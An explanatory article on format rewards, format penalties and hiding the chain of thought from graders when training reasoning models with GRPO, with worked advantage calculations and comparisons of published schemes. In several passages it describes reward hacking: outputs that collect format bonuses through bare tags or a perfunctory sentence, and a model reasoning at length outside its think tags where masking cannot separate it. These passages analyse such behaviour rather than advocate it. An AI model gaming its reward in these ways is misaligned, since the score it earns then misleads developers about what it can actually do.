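# Format penalties and hiding the chain of thought from the reward model in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

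## Which parts of a reasoning model's output are rewarded, and which are hidden?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it writes a response for the user. Developers build such models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a simple rule, a suite of software tests or another model.

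Developers often add a format reward, which is extra reward for keeping the chain of thought and the response in a fixed layout. A format penalty reduces the reward when the model breaks that layout. Many developers also hide the chain of thought from the grader, which is called CoT masking. The model still writes the reasoning and learns from it, but the score depends only on the response.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), is a much-copied example of the basic recipe. DeepSeek-AI trained it by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to continue text. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

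### One output, split into its parts

DeepSeek put every training question into the same short template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons before answering. The assistant is supposed to put its reasoning between `<think>` and `</think>` tags and its answer between `<answer>` and `</answer>` tags. The training question follows this description, and the model continues the text from there.

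Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 6?" An invented output in this format might run as follows.

| Part | Symbol | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | x | The template, with "What is 17 × 6?" filled in |
| Chain of thought, between the think tags | z | "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42. 60 + 42 = 112. Wait, that should be 102." |
| Response, between the answer tags | y | "102" |

The letters x, y and z follow *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). The model first samples z given x, then samples y given both x and z. Because the model writes the working (z) before the answer (y), the working can change the answer.

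A small test in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) shows how much the chain of thought can change the answer. Eleven models were asked to add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, got about 5% right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when the prompt already contained the running totals. All eleven models improved. The test somewhat overstates the effect, because the experimenters supplied correct totals and left only the last addition to the model.

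The four tags belong to neither z nor y. The model has to produce them itself, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can omit a tag or write one twice.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

A training step begins by sampling several outputs from the model for each question. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, or 512 outputs in all. Each output could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and up to 65,536 late in the run. The grader then scores each output, and the update adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of higher-scoring outputs more probable in their context.

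The simplest graders are rules. For a mathematics question, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For competition programming, it runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek required the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that the program could find it.

Rules can't grade a task that has no single right answer, such as writing a letter or an essay outline, so developers use a reward model, a trained model that takes in text and returns a score. DeepSeek trained two for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by another DeepSeek model, and this model scores only the final summary that follows the reasoning. It trained the safety model on a set of 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and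 this model scores the reasoning as well as the summary. The training of a single model can therefore combine graders that score the chain of thought with graders that never receive it.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, separates outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete output, from process reward models, which score every reasoning step. The survey defines an outcome reward model as taking in the whole reasoning trajectory, although the standard term suggests that it scores only the answer. Whether to mask the chain of thought is therefore a separate decision from whether to use an outcome reward model.

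A bare score of 1 does not tell the training algorithm much, because on an easy question every output may earn it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1-Zero, therefore compares each output with the others sampled for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. If a group has G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

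that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of five outputs. If correctness is the only reward and a weak model reaches the correct answer, 102, only in the output above, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 once and 0.04 four times, which average 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct output gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. (Code that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation gives +1.79 and −0.45.) If all five outputs were right, or all five wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the group would not push the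 model in any direction.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an output receives the same advantage, including the tokens of the hidden reasoning. The +2 goes to "102" in the response and equally to each token of z, including the slip "60 + 42 = 112". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main problem of this set-up as having one final reward supervise many tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds that a single advantage for all tokens can make the updates noisier. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, but that requires a grader that reads the steps.

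A grader that reads only the answer "102" therefore still determines whether the whole chain of thought becomes more or less likely. Bhaskar and colleagues write the goal of this training as maximizing the average of r(y, x), where r is the reward, x is the prompt and y is the final answer. The average is taken over the prompts and everything the model writes in reply, including the chain of thought, z. The model samples both z and y, but the reward depends only on y and x.

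### Hidden from the user, the grader or the update

People use "hiding the chain of thought" to describe several largely unrelated practices. One is a company hiding it from users, which is a product decision and doesn't change training. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted example reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but couldn't access the real chain of thought, so they prompted the model to write a simulated one. An outsider cannot infer from this whether any of Google's graders read the real one.

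CoT masking hides the chain of thought from the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues did this in their own training runs, where the reward model scored only the text after the closing think tag. Whether to hide the reasoning from the reward model is a separate decision from whether to hide it from users, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. Its helpfulness reward model does not see the reasoning, but DeepSeek had the reasoning in its starting examples rewritten in a first-person style because users find that more engaging, which only makes sense if users see it.

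Loss masking excludes chosen tokens from the training update by deleting their terms from the GRPO objective, which sums over all the tokens of an output. If a developer deleted the terms for z, the model would learn to write "102" after this particular working, but the reward would put no direct pressure on the working itself. CoT masking, despite the similar name, keeps all the terms for z in the sum, so the reward still shapes the reasoning.

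For the 17 × 6 output, with each kind of hiding applied alone:

| | The user sees | The grader reads | The update acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | the working and "102" | the working and "102" | the working and "102" |
| Hiding from the user | "102" | the working and "102" | the working and "102" |
| CoT masking | the working and "102" | "102" | the working and "102" |
| Loss masking of z | the working and "102" | the working and "102" | "102" |

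In Hanna and Corrado's theory, an output token is a thought if it will not affect how the grader evaluates the response, and an action if it will. The sentence "60 + 42 is 102" is therefore a thought between the think tags and an action between the answer tags.

### The parser

To mask the chain of thought, a program called a parser has to find where it ends. Parsers are usually quite crude. Hugging Face's *Response Parsing*, from the documentation of a widely used software library, gives the parser for a small open model called SmolLM3. It is a single regular expression (a search pattern for text) that stores the text between an opening think tag and the next closing one as "thinking", and the text after that, up to the end of the model's turn, as "content". On the 17 × 6 output, it would store the working as "thinking" and "102", still wrapped in its answer tags, as "content". One more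 step strips those tags.

Each family of models needs its own pattern for separating the reasoning from the answer. SGLang is a program for running models, and its *Reasoning Parser* documentation lists think tags for DeepSeek's and Qwen's models and special delimiters for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has no think tags and instead labels text by channel, with one channel for analysis and another for the final message. *Reasoning Outputs*, the documentation for a similar program called vLLM, describes how it returns the reasoning in a field separate from the answer. If nobody has configured a reasoning parser, vLLM's code returns the entire output as content and raises no error. A training pipeline that used the content field for grading would then be showing the grader the chain of thought.

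Malformed outputs cause more trouble. Suppose the model's reasoning reaches the correct answer, 102, then stops without a closing think tag. The SmolLM3 pattern treats the think block as optional, so if there is no complete block, it classifies the whole output as content. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, offers two correctness rewards that treat such an output differently. The plain one, according to Hugging Face's documentation, checks the output without first removing the reasoning, so it would presumably find the correct answer and reward it. The other is specific to reasoning models. In an example from a copy of the documentation on Mintlify, it gives a score of 0 to a correct boxed answer inside a think block that never closes.

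Suppose the model closes the reasoning block, reasons a little more, closes it a second time and then answers. The SmolLM3 pattern cuts at the first closing tag, which leaves the extra reasoning in the content. TRL's reasoning-specific reward cuts at the last one, which removes it. Neither parser is wrong, but they define y differently, so a grader would score different text depending on which one is used.

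Even a perfect parser finds only tags, and a model can reason on either side of them. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models in a mode where the template inserts an empty, closed think block, so everything the model writes counts as response. Over training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response, and accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. The model was reasoning at length in the part of the output that nominally contained no reasoning. When the researchers exaggerated the effect of training by tripling its change to the weights, 51% of responses contained a closing think tag for a block the model had never opened.

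Format rewards and CoT masking are linked because the parser can send the grader the response alone only if the model writes the boundary between its reasoning and its response. If the boundary is missing, the developer must either let the grader read the whole output, including the reasoning, or give no credit for an answer that may be correct. TRL's reasoning-specific reward gives no credit in this case. Its documentation lists it as a measure of accuracy, but it works as a format penalty when the model never closes its think block.

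## How is the format scored, and what does each scheme teach?

To score the format, a developer needs a program that checks the layout and a rule that combines the result with the answer's score. The rule usually matters more, because it determines whether training makes a correct answer in the wrong layout more or less likely.

### Checking the layout

The simplest check is all or nothing. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, part of the documentation for the TRL library, describes one that returns 1.0 if the reasoning sits between an opening and a closing think tag, and 0.0 otherwise. Its two example outputs have the same reasoning and answer, but one lacks the closing tag and gets 0.0.

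A model that never produces the layout learns nothing from this check, because every output in the group scores 0 and none has an advantage over the others. Partial credit gives such a model something to improve on. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles with two format rewards from Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. One reward gives 0.25 for each of the four think and answer tags that occurs exactly once, so an output that closes its think block twice gets 0.75. The other searches for a complete think block followed by a complete answer block and gives the fraction of the output's characters that fall within the match, so stray text before or after the two blocks lowers the reward.

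Neither reward depends on the text between the tags. Under the published code, four bare tags in the right order, with no reasoning or answer, would get full marks on both. The same tags in reverse order would still get full marks for the tag count but none for the pattern.

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) requires three blocks in each output, for perception, thinking and the answer, and also scores their order. Each of the six tags earns 0.5 if it occurs exactly once and loses 0.5 otherwise. The correct order earns another 1.0. An output also earns 0.5 for meeting a boundary condition, such as starting with the perception tag, and loses 1.0 for failing it. The paper argues that this detail separates nearly correct layouts from badly malformed ones, making training smoother than it would be with a yes-or-no check.

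### Combining the layout with the answer

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. If each is worth 1 point, a wrong answer in the right format earns as much as a correct answer in the wrong format. The paper says the format reward was meant to mark off the reasoning clearly, for interpretability and later analysis. For R1's general tasks, DeepSeek also added a format reward to the reward model's score.

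Other developers check the answer only if the layout passes. Mistral's first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025), had to start each output with a think tag and include exactly one pair of think tags. After the reasoning, it had to put mathematical answers in a box and code in a marked block. An output that failed any of these conditions got 0 and was not graded further. One that passed got 0.1, plus 0.9 if its answer was correct. PyTorch documents nearly the same scores for a number puzzle: 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a valid answer tag, and 0 otherwise.

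Some schemes give format errors a negative score. *FEVO* (2025), which trains models for financial reasoning, gives −2.0 to a malformed output without checking its answer, −1.5 to a wrong answer and +2.0 to a correct one. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft model, replaces the accuracy score with −1.0 for a faulty think block and −0.5 for a missing end-of-output marker.

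Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, penalize different failures in separate tiers. Their model writes code to check its own reasoning steps, so it can fail in more ways. Endless repetition, a timeout or more than six tool calls counts as a fatal error. A missing closing tag, an answer the program can't extract or four to six tool calls counts as an invalid format. A correct answer in a valid output scores about +4 and a wrong one about −2. With the published settings, the formula gives −4 for an invalid format and −6 for a fatal error, but the paper's pseudocode lists −6 and −8. Both versions rank the outcomes in the same order, but the difference in scores matters below.

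Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, wanted a format reward that could not outweigh accuracy. They trained models that had seen no examples of the layout beforehand, so the reward had to teach the layout and the reasoning together. A correct answer is worth 1.0. The format part works as follows:

| Feature of the output | Points |
|---|---|
| A valid closing think tag | +0.375 |
| Some text after the reasoning | +0.375 |
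| An invented turn by the user | −0.75 |
| An empty think block | −0.6 |
| Heavy repetition | −0.5 |
| Missing or unclosed tags | −0.3 |

The bonuses add up to at most 0.75. Kazakov and Javat kept this below the 1.0 for a correct answer to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. But a wrong answer in a perfect layout still earns 0.75, while a correct answer inside an unclosed think block should earn only 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, because their accuracy check strips the tags and takes the last boxed answer wherever it appears. The cap applies only to the bonuses, and the 0.3 penalty brings the full difference between the two layouts to 1.05, which is more than a correct answer is worth.

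The penalty for an empty think block is easier to justify. It cuts the format score from 0.75 to 0.15, so a model can't get most of the bonus by opening the block and immediately closing it. The model can still avoid the penalty by writing one meaningless sentence in the block, since the rule penalizes only empty blocks.

Finally, a developer can leave out the format term. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, did this in its mathematics runs, which rewarded only a correct final answer and a length below 4,000 tokens. The layout can still affect the reward if the accuracy check misses answers in malformed outputs. TRL's reasoning-specific accuracy check, for example, misses the answer when the think block never closes.

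### Four outputs under each scheme

Suppose a group has four outputs: correct and well formed, correct but malformed, wrong but well formed, and wrong and malformed. If accuracy and format are each worth 1 point, and the accuracy check can still find the answer in a malformed output, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO's advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training encourages the first output and discourages the last. It neither encourages nor discourages the middle two, although only one of them is correct.

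Now suppose every malformed output gets −1, a correct well-formed one gets 1 and a wrong well-formed one gets 0. The rewards are 1, −1, 0 and −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The advantages are +1.51, −0.90, +0.30 and −0.90. Training then discourages the correct but malformed output (−0.90) and encourages the wrong but well-formed one (+0.30). The −0.90 applies to all the sound reasoning in the malformed output, not just to the place where a tag is missing.

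The table gives the advantages for these and the other schemes, always dividing by the group's standard deviation so that the rows are comparable.

| Scheme | Correct, well formed | Correct, malformed | Wrong, well formed | Wrong, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (2, 1, 1, 0) | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Malformed gets −1 (1, −1, 0, −1) | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| *Magistral* (1, 0, 0.1, 0) | +1.72 | −0.65 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
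| *FEVO* (2, −2, −1.5, −2) | +1.72 | −0.67 | −0.37 | −0.67 |
| Cao and colleagues, by formula (4, −4, −2, −4) | +1.68 | −0.76 | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Kazakov and Javat (1.75, 0.7, 0.75, −0.3) | +1.41 | −0.03 | +0.03 | −1.41 |
| No format term, answer found anyway (1, 1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No format term, malformed answer missed (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Every scheme that does not grade malformed outputs discourages the correct but malformed one, but the schemes differ in how they treat the wrong but well-formed one. The format gap is the reward difference between a wrong well-formed output and a malformed one, and the accuracy gap is the difference between a correct well-formed output and a wrong well-formed one. In this group, the wrong but well-formed output gets a positive advantage whenever the format gap is more than half the accuracy gap. The format and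 accuracy gaps are 0.1 and 0.9 for *Magistral*, and 2 and 6 for Cao and colleagues' formula, so the wrong output gets a negative advantage in both cases. However, Cao and colleagues' pseudocode gives −6 for an invalid format, which widens the format gap to 4 and changes the wrong output's advantage from −0.15 to +0.12.

The result also depends on the rest of the group. If all the other outputs were correct and well formed, a wrong but well-formed one would have a negative advantage under any of these schemes. The perverse case arises only when many outputs in the group are malformed, which is most likely early in training.

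The two zeros in the first row are an example of a general problem. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that if a developer adds up the rewards before GRPO normalizes them, any two outputs with the same weighted sum receive the same advantage. Unequal weights would break this tie. With accuracy worth 1 and format worth 0.1, the correct but malformed output gets 1 and the wrong but well-formed one gets 0.1, if the program still grades malformed outputs.

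### Why a small weight may not stay small

Giving the format reward a low weight can keep it from dominating. Zhao and colleagues weighted each of their two format rewards at 0.05, against 1.0 for a correct answer, so perfect formatting is worth 0.1. This works as intended in a group with both correct and wrong answers. For example, rewards of 1.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1.73, −0.43, −0.65 and −0.65, so the formatted wrong answer does only slightly better than the unformatted ones.

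But suppose the question is too hard and all four answers are wrong. Two are well formed and two have no tags, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is also 0.05, which makes the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. With a format weight of 1, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be exactly the same. In general, if only the format varies within a group, multiplying its weight by any positive number multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by that number, and it cancels. (Most code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancelling fails for extremely small weights.)

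Zhao and colleagues did divide by the standard deviation, and their starting model could solve few of the puzzles. Groups with no correct answers were therefore probably common at first, and in those groups the format affected training as strongly as correctness would in a group where only correctness varied. This could be useful, since a model that can't yet solve the problems can still learn the layout. But it makes the weight of 0.05 a poor guide to how strongly training pushed the model toward the format.

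Liu and colleagues describe the same loss of information in groups of two outputs. If one output satisfies neither reward, the advantages do not depend on whether the other satisfies one or both. The practice that causes this, normalizing the summed rewards, is still common. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, adds weighted rewards for the answer and the format and divides by the standard deviation of the sum, although it also uses separate rewards for parts of the reasoning.

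Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation prevents the cancelling. Kazakov and Javat subtract the group's mean and don't divide. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, but two outputs have perfect layouts and two have no tags. The rewards are 0.75, 0.75, −0.3 and −0.3, and the advantages are ±0.525. Halving all the format points would halve the advantages. In *Magistral*, Mistral subtracted the group's mean but then divided by the standard deviation of a minibatch, which contains outputs for many questions. In the all-wrong group, rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 become ±0.05 before the division, and they stay small next to the advantages from groups where some answers were correct.

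Removing the division can cause problems too. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Before training, 4.7% of its outputs had the correct format. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 76%. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, while accuracy was about the same (29.3%, against 30.2% with it). One possible reason is that the 1-point format reward was small next to the 6-point range of the correctness reward, and without the division nothing magnified it. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

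The paper's solution, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and rescales the sum across the whole batch. In the tool-calling test, 81% of its outputs had the correct format and its accuracy was 32.8%, both somewhat better than with ordinary GRPO. With a model twice the size, the format score improved by less than a point.

Separate normalization can still leave the correct but malformed output tied with the wrong but well-formed one. In the group of four, the accuracy rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 become +1, +1, −1, −1 and the format rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 become +1, −1, +1, −1, so the sums are +2, 0, 0 and −2. The tie breaks only when correct answers and well-formed outputs differ in frequency. If a second wrong, well-formed output replaces the wrong, malformed one, the correct but malformed output gets −0.73 because its format failure is now the only one in the group,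 while the two wrong outputs get −0.42 each.

This effect grows as a model masters the format. Suppose half the answers in a group of 16 are correct, and one of the correct outputs is the only malformed one. Ordinary GRPO with equal weights gives that output −0.88. Separate normalization gives it +1 for its answer and −3.87 for its format, or −2.87 in total before the final rescaling. Separate normalization would therefore penalize a rare formatting error in a correct answer far more than a wrong answer.

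Two papers on models that work with images also recommend normalizing each reward separately. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) argues that a format reward can reach its maximum early, dominate the total and dilute the accuracy signal. The format reward does dominate the total, but it can dilute the accuracy signal only in groups where some outputs still fail the format check. When every output passes, subtracting the group's mean removes the format reward, so rewards of 2, 2, 1 and 1 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) argues more convincingly that when rewards share a denominator, the one with the largest scale dominates. This applies to a format score with a range of several points, unless the developer gives it a low weight.

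### When guessing pays better than reasoning

The four outputs show what training does with text the model has already written. Over many steps, the scheme can also change what kind of text the model writes. Suppose the model can either reason at length, which gives better answers but sometimes breaks the layout, or write a short guess that always follows the layout.

Let f be the format reward, with a correct answer worth 1 more, and let a malformed output score zero. The guess is correct with probability g, so it earns g + f on average. The reasoning stays well formed with probability s, and its answer is then correct with probability p, so it earns s(p + f). Reasoning has the higher average reward only if

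$$s(p+f) > g+f, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad f < \frac{sp-g}{1-s}$$

where the second form assumes that s is less than 1.

Suppose guessing has accuracy g = 0.3 and always keeps the layout, while reasoning has accuracy p = 0.6 but keeps the layout with probability s = 0.7. With a format reward of f = 1, the expected reward is 1.3 for guessing and 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 for reasoning, so the scheme favors guessing. With f = 0.1, the expected rewards are 0.4 and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it favors reasoning. The two are equal at f = 0.4.

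A penalty works the same way as a bonus. If malformed outputs lose m points instead of scoring zero, the condition becomes f + m < (sp − g)/(1 − s), so only the sum f + m matters. A penalty of 1 with no bonus is therefore as risky as a bonus of 1 with no penalty. With the numbers above, reasoning would average 0.42 − 0.3 = 0.12 under that penalty, and guessing would average 0.3.

To compare the published schemes, one can divide each format gap by its accuracy gap. This gives 0.11 for *Magistral* and 0.14 for *FEVO*, both well below the break-even point of 0.4. For Cao and colleagues it is 0.33 by their formula and 0.67 by their pseudocode, on opposite sides of it. (The break-even point itself depends on the invented values of g, p and s, so this is only a comparison of how much room each scheme leaves.)

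Schemes that still credit a correct answer in a malformed output are more forgiving. Reasoning then earns p + sf and beats guessing when f < (p − g)/(1 − s). In the example, the break-even point is f = 1, so equal weights for format and correctness would produce a tie. Kazakov and Javat's gap of 1.05 is slightly above that point, so a guess after a perfunctory sentence of reasoning would earn 1.05, while real reasoning would earn 1.035. A guess after an empty think block would earn only 0.45, so their penalty for empty thinking does discourage guessing without any written reasoning.

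The problem depends on questions that a model can often guess, such as yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. A guess at a competition mathematics problem is almost never right. With g = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, reasoning still gets the higher reward at f = 1 (1.12 versus 1). This may partly explain why R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer despite its equal weights. The problem also shrinks as the model learns the layout. If s rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the break-even value of f rises from 0.4 to 2.4. Training the model on examples of the layout before reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

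On very hard questions, where neither guessing nor reasoning ever finds the answer, p and g are both zero, so guessing earns f while reasoning earns only sf. Any positive format reward then favours guessing. A low format weight doesn't weaken this effect in these groups, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. If long attempts break the layout more often than short ones, which seems likely when some run out of tokens before closing the think block, training would push the model towards giving up early on the questions that need the most work.

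Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving outputs that hit the length limit out of the training update, a form of loss masking. Their models' outputs nonetheless grew quickly, shrank for a while and then levelled off. They attributed the temporary decline to the models adapting to the format constraints at the 8,192-token limit.

### Paying for the format only when the answer is right

Changing the reward weights is a blunt way to make a model prioritize the harder goal. Liu and colleagues tested this with rewards for accuracy and length. Staying under 4,000 tokens was the easier goal, and their smallest mathematics model achieved it almost perfectly within about 100 steps while its accuracy temporarily fell. With a larger model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often outputs exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed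 it.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with ordinary GRPO. But outputs also exceeded the length limit more often. Under GRPO, the share of outputs over 4,000 tokens rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

The experiment concerned length, but a developer could treat format the same way, since format, like length, is usually easier to get right than the answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a good layout earns another only when the answer is correct, the rewards in the group of four are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The scheme that gives −1 to malformed outputs produces the same advantages, but with those of the two middle outputs swapped. Training now mildly encourages the correct but malformed output and discourages the wrong but well-formed one.

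Under this scheme, a model learns nothing about the layout from questions it always gets wrong. If the model starts out knowing neither the layout nor how to solve the problems, as Kazakov and Javat's did, that could be most of the early training. The scheme also requires a program that can find the answer in a malformed output. If the program can't, malformed outputs score zero, and only well-formed correct answers earn anything. Even then, a format bonus no longer favours guessing, because reasoning earns more whenever sp is greater than g, whatever the value of f.

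### Checks that no output can pass

Sometimes even a well-formed output can't get credit for its format. In a February 2025 post to the Open-R1 project, *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, lewtun looked into why some models never seemed to learn the format. Qwen and Llama models picked it up almost immediately, but DeepSeek's distilled models, small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, did not, even though they already wrote their reasoning in a think block.

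The cause was the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the single string of text that a model reads. DeepSeek's template writes the opening think tag at the end of the prompt, and the model continues from there. The format check received only the model's continuation, so the opening tag it looked for was never there. When asked for 1 + 1, the model produced its reasoning, a closing think tag and the correct answer, as intended, but the check would still have failed it.

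The template also caused trouble by deleting everything up to the closing think tag when it processed a finished reply. It presumably does this because a chat program doesn't need to show a model its old reasoning, but any check that ran on the reprocessed text would find no reasoning. The Open-R1 check also required answer tags, which the distilled models did not write unless the prompt told them to.

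A fault that makes every output fail the format check is fairly harmless if developers simply add the format reward to the accuracy reward. Every output gets 0 for format, but the accuracy reward still works. If the scheme grades only well-formed outputs, the model would learn nothing, because every output would get the same reward. Under *Phi-4-reasoning*'s rule, for example, that reward would be −1.0.

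Contributors to the thread suggested several fixes, including putting the missing tag back in front of the output before checking it. The sample code for this fix also dropped the requirement for answer tags and would accept an output that stopped right after its reasoning. The project settled on letting users supply their own chat template. lewtun concluded that the distilled models probably didn't need a format reward.

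A format reward can stay at zero even when the check works. Another contributor to the thread trained SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct and found that it learned both accuracy and format when the learning rate rose gradually at the start. Without this warm-up, it learned accuracy faster but its format reward stayed at 0. A broken check would look the same on a training chart. Running one hand-written, well-formed output through the whole pipeline would distinguish the two cases, because a working check would give it the full format reward.

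Smaller faults are harder to notice because they affect only some outputs. Zhao and colleagues' published pattern allows at most one whitespace character between the closing think tag and the opening answer tag. A blank line there takes two newline characters, so an otherwise perfect output that contains one gets 0 from the pattern reward but still gets the full tag reward. At a weight of 0.05, this hardly matters in a group with both right and wrong answers. But if every answer in the group is wrong and every output has all four tags, the blank line could be the only difference in reward. Dividing by the standard deviation would then cancel the small weight, and the advantages would depend entirely on the blank line.

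## What have experiments found about format rewards?

Some experiments have found that format rewards help, while others have found that they make no difference or do harm. The result depends mostly on how often the model follows the format before training, how large the format reward is, and whether a malformed output would lose its reward anyway. Most of the evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers repeat a training run with one component removed. These experiments mostly used small open models, so it's unclear how well the results apply to the largest ones.

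### Strict penalties at the start of training

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models (models that had only learned to continue text) on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they compared this with a stricter reward that gave −1 to any output that broke the required format, for example by leaving the final answer outside a box.

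Under the strict reward, Llama's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen, which mostly followed the format from the start, did well at first but later lost accuracy, and its chain of thought became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures. Both models could learn the task, since under the standard reward Llama's average over several mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% and Qwen's from 40.3% to 55.2%.

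Zeng and colleagues attribute Llama's failure to its low initial compliance with the format. A base model often solves a problem without boxing the answer, and the penalty discourages those correct solutions.

Qwen's later decline is harder to explain, because a model that nearly always uses the box should rarely be penalized. The penalty may have fallen mainly on long outputs. An output that runs out of tokens before its final answer has no box, so it would get −1 instead of the standard reward of 0. That would push the model toward shorter reasoning, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

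The format in this experiment was a boxed final answer, which limits what the results show about think tags. A box marks the answer but does not separate the chain of thought from the response, so a parser could still hide the reasoning if the box were missing. Llama might also have learned think tags more easily than boxes, especially if the prompt had already opened the think block. The proposed mechanism should still apply to any format that a model often breaks while answering correctly. But Zeng and colleagues tested only one penalty size, so their results don't show whether a penalty of 0.1 would have done the same damage.

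DeepSeek trained R1-Zero successfully with equal weights for format and accuracy, so a large format reward need not ruin training. However, R1-Zero started from a model with 671 billion parameters, which probably followed the template far more reliably than Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek also added the format reward to the accuracy reward, so a correct answer could still earn credit despite a format error. Without a matching run that lacked the format reward, it is unclear whether the reward helped.

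The same is true of a later project at Tencent. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team with the same surnames, trained Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. On questions with known answers, a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. The right format added 0.5, a quarter of the difference between a correct and a wrong answer. The larger model reached 59.7% on AIME 2024.

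On open-ended tasks, though, the Tencent team found that the format reward did little to encourage reasoning. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model without a length penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the text between the thinking tags stayed about the same length. They fixed this by penalizing answers that were much longer than the reasoning before them.

Developers can also raise initial compliance by training the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, but this can lower its final accuracy. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B on short mathematics solutions for 100 or 500 steps. Both versions started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the base model, but finished it with lower accuracy and shorter responses than the base model did, and the 500-step version did worst. The harm may come from imitating short solutions rather than from learning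 a format, so examples with long chains of thought might avoid it.

### Rewards that a shortcut can collect

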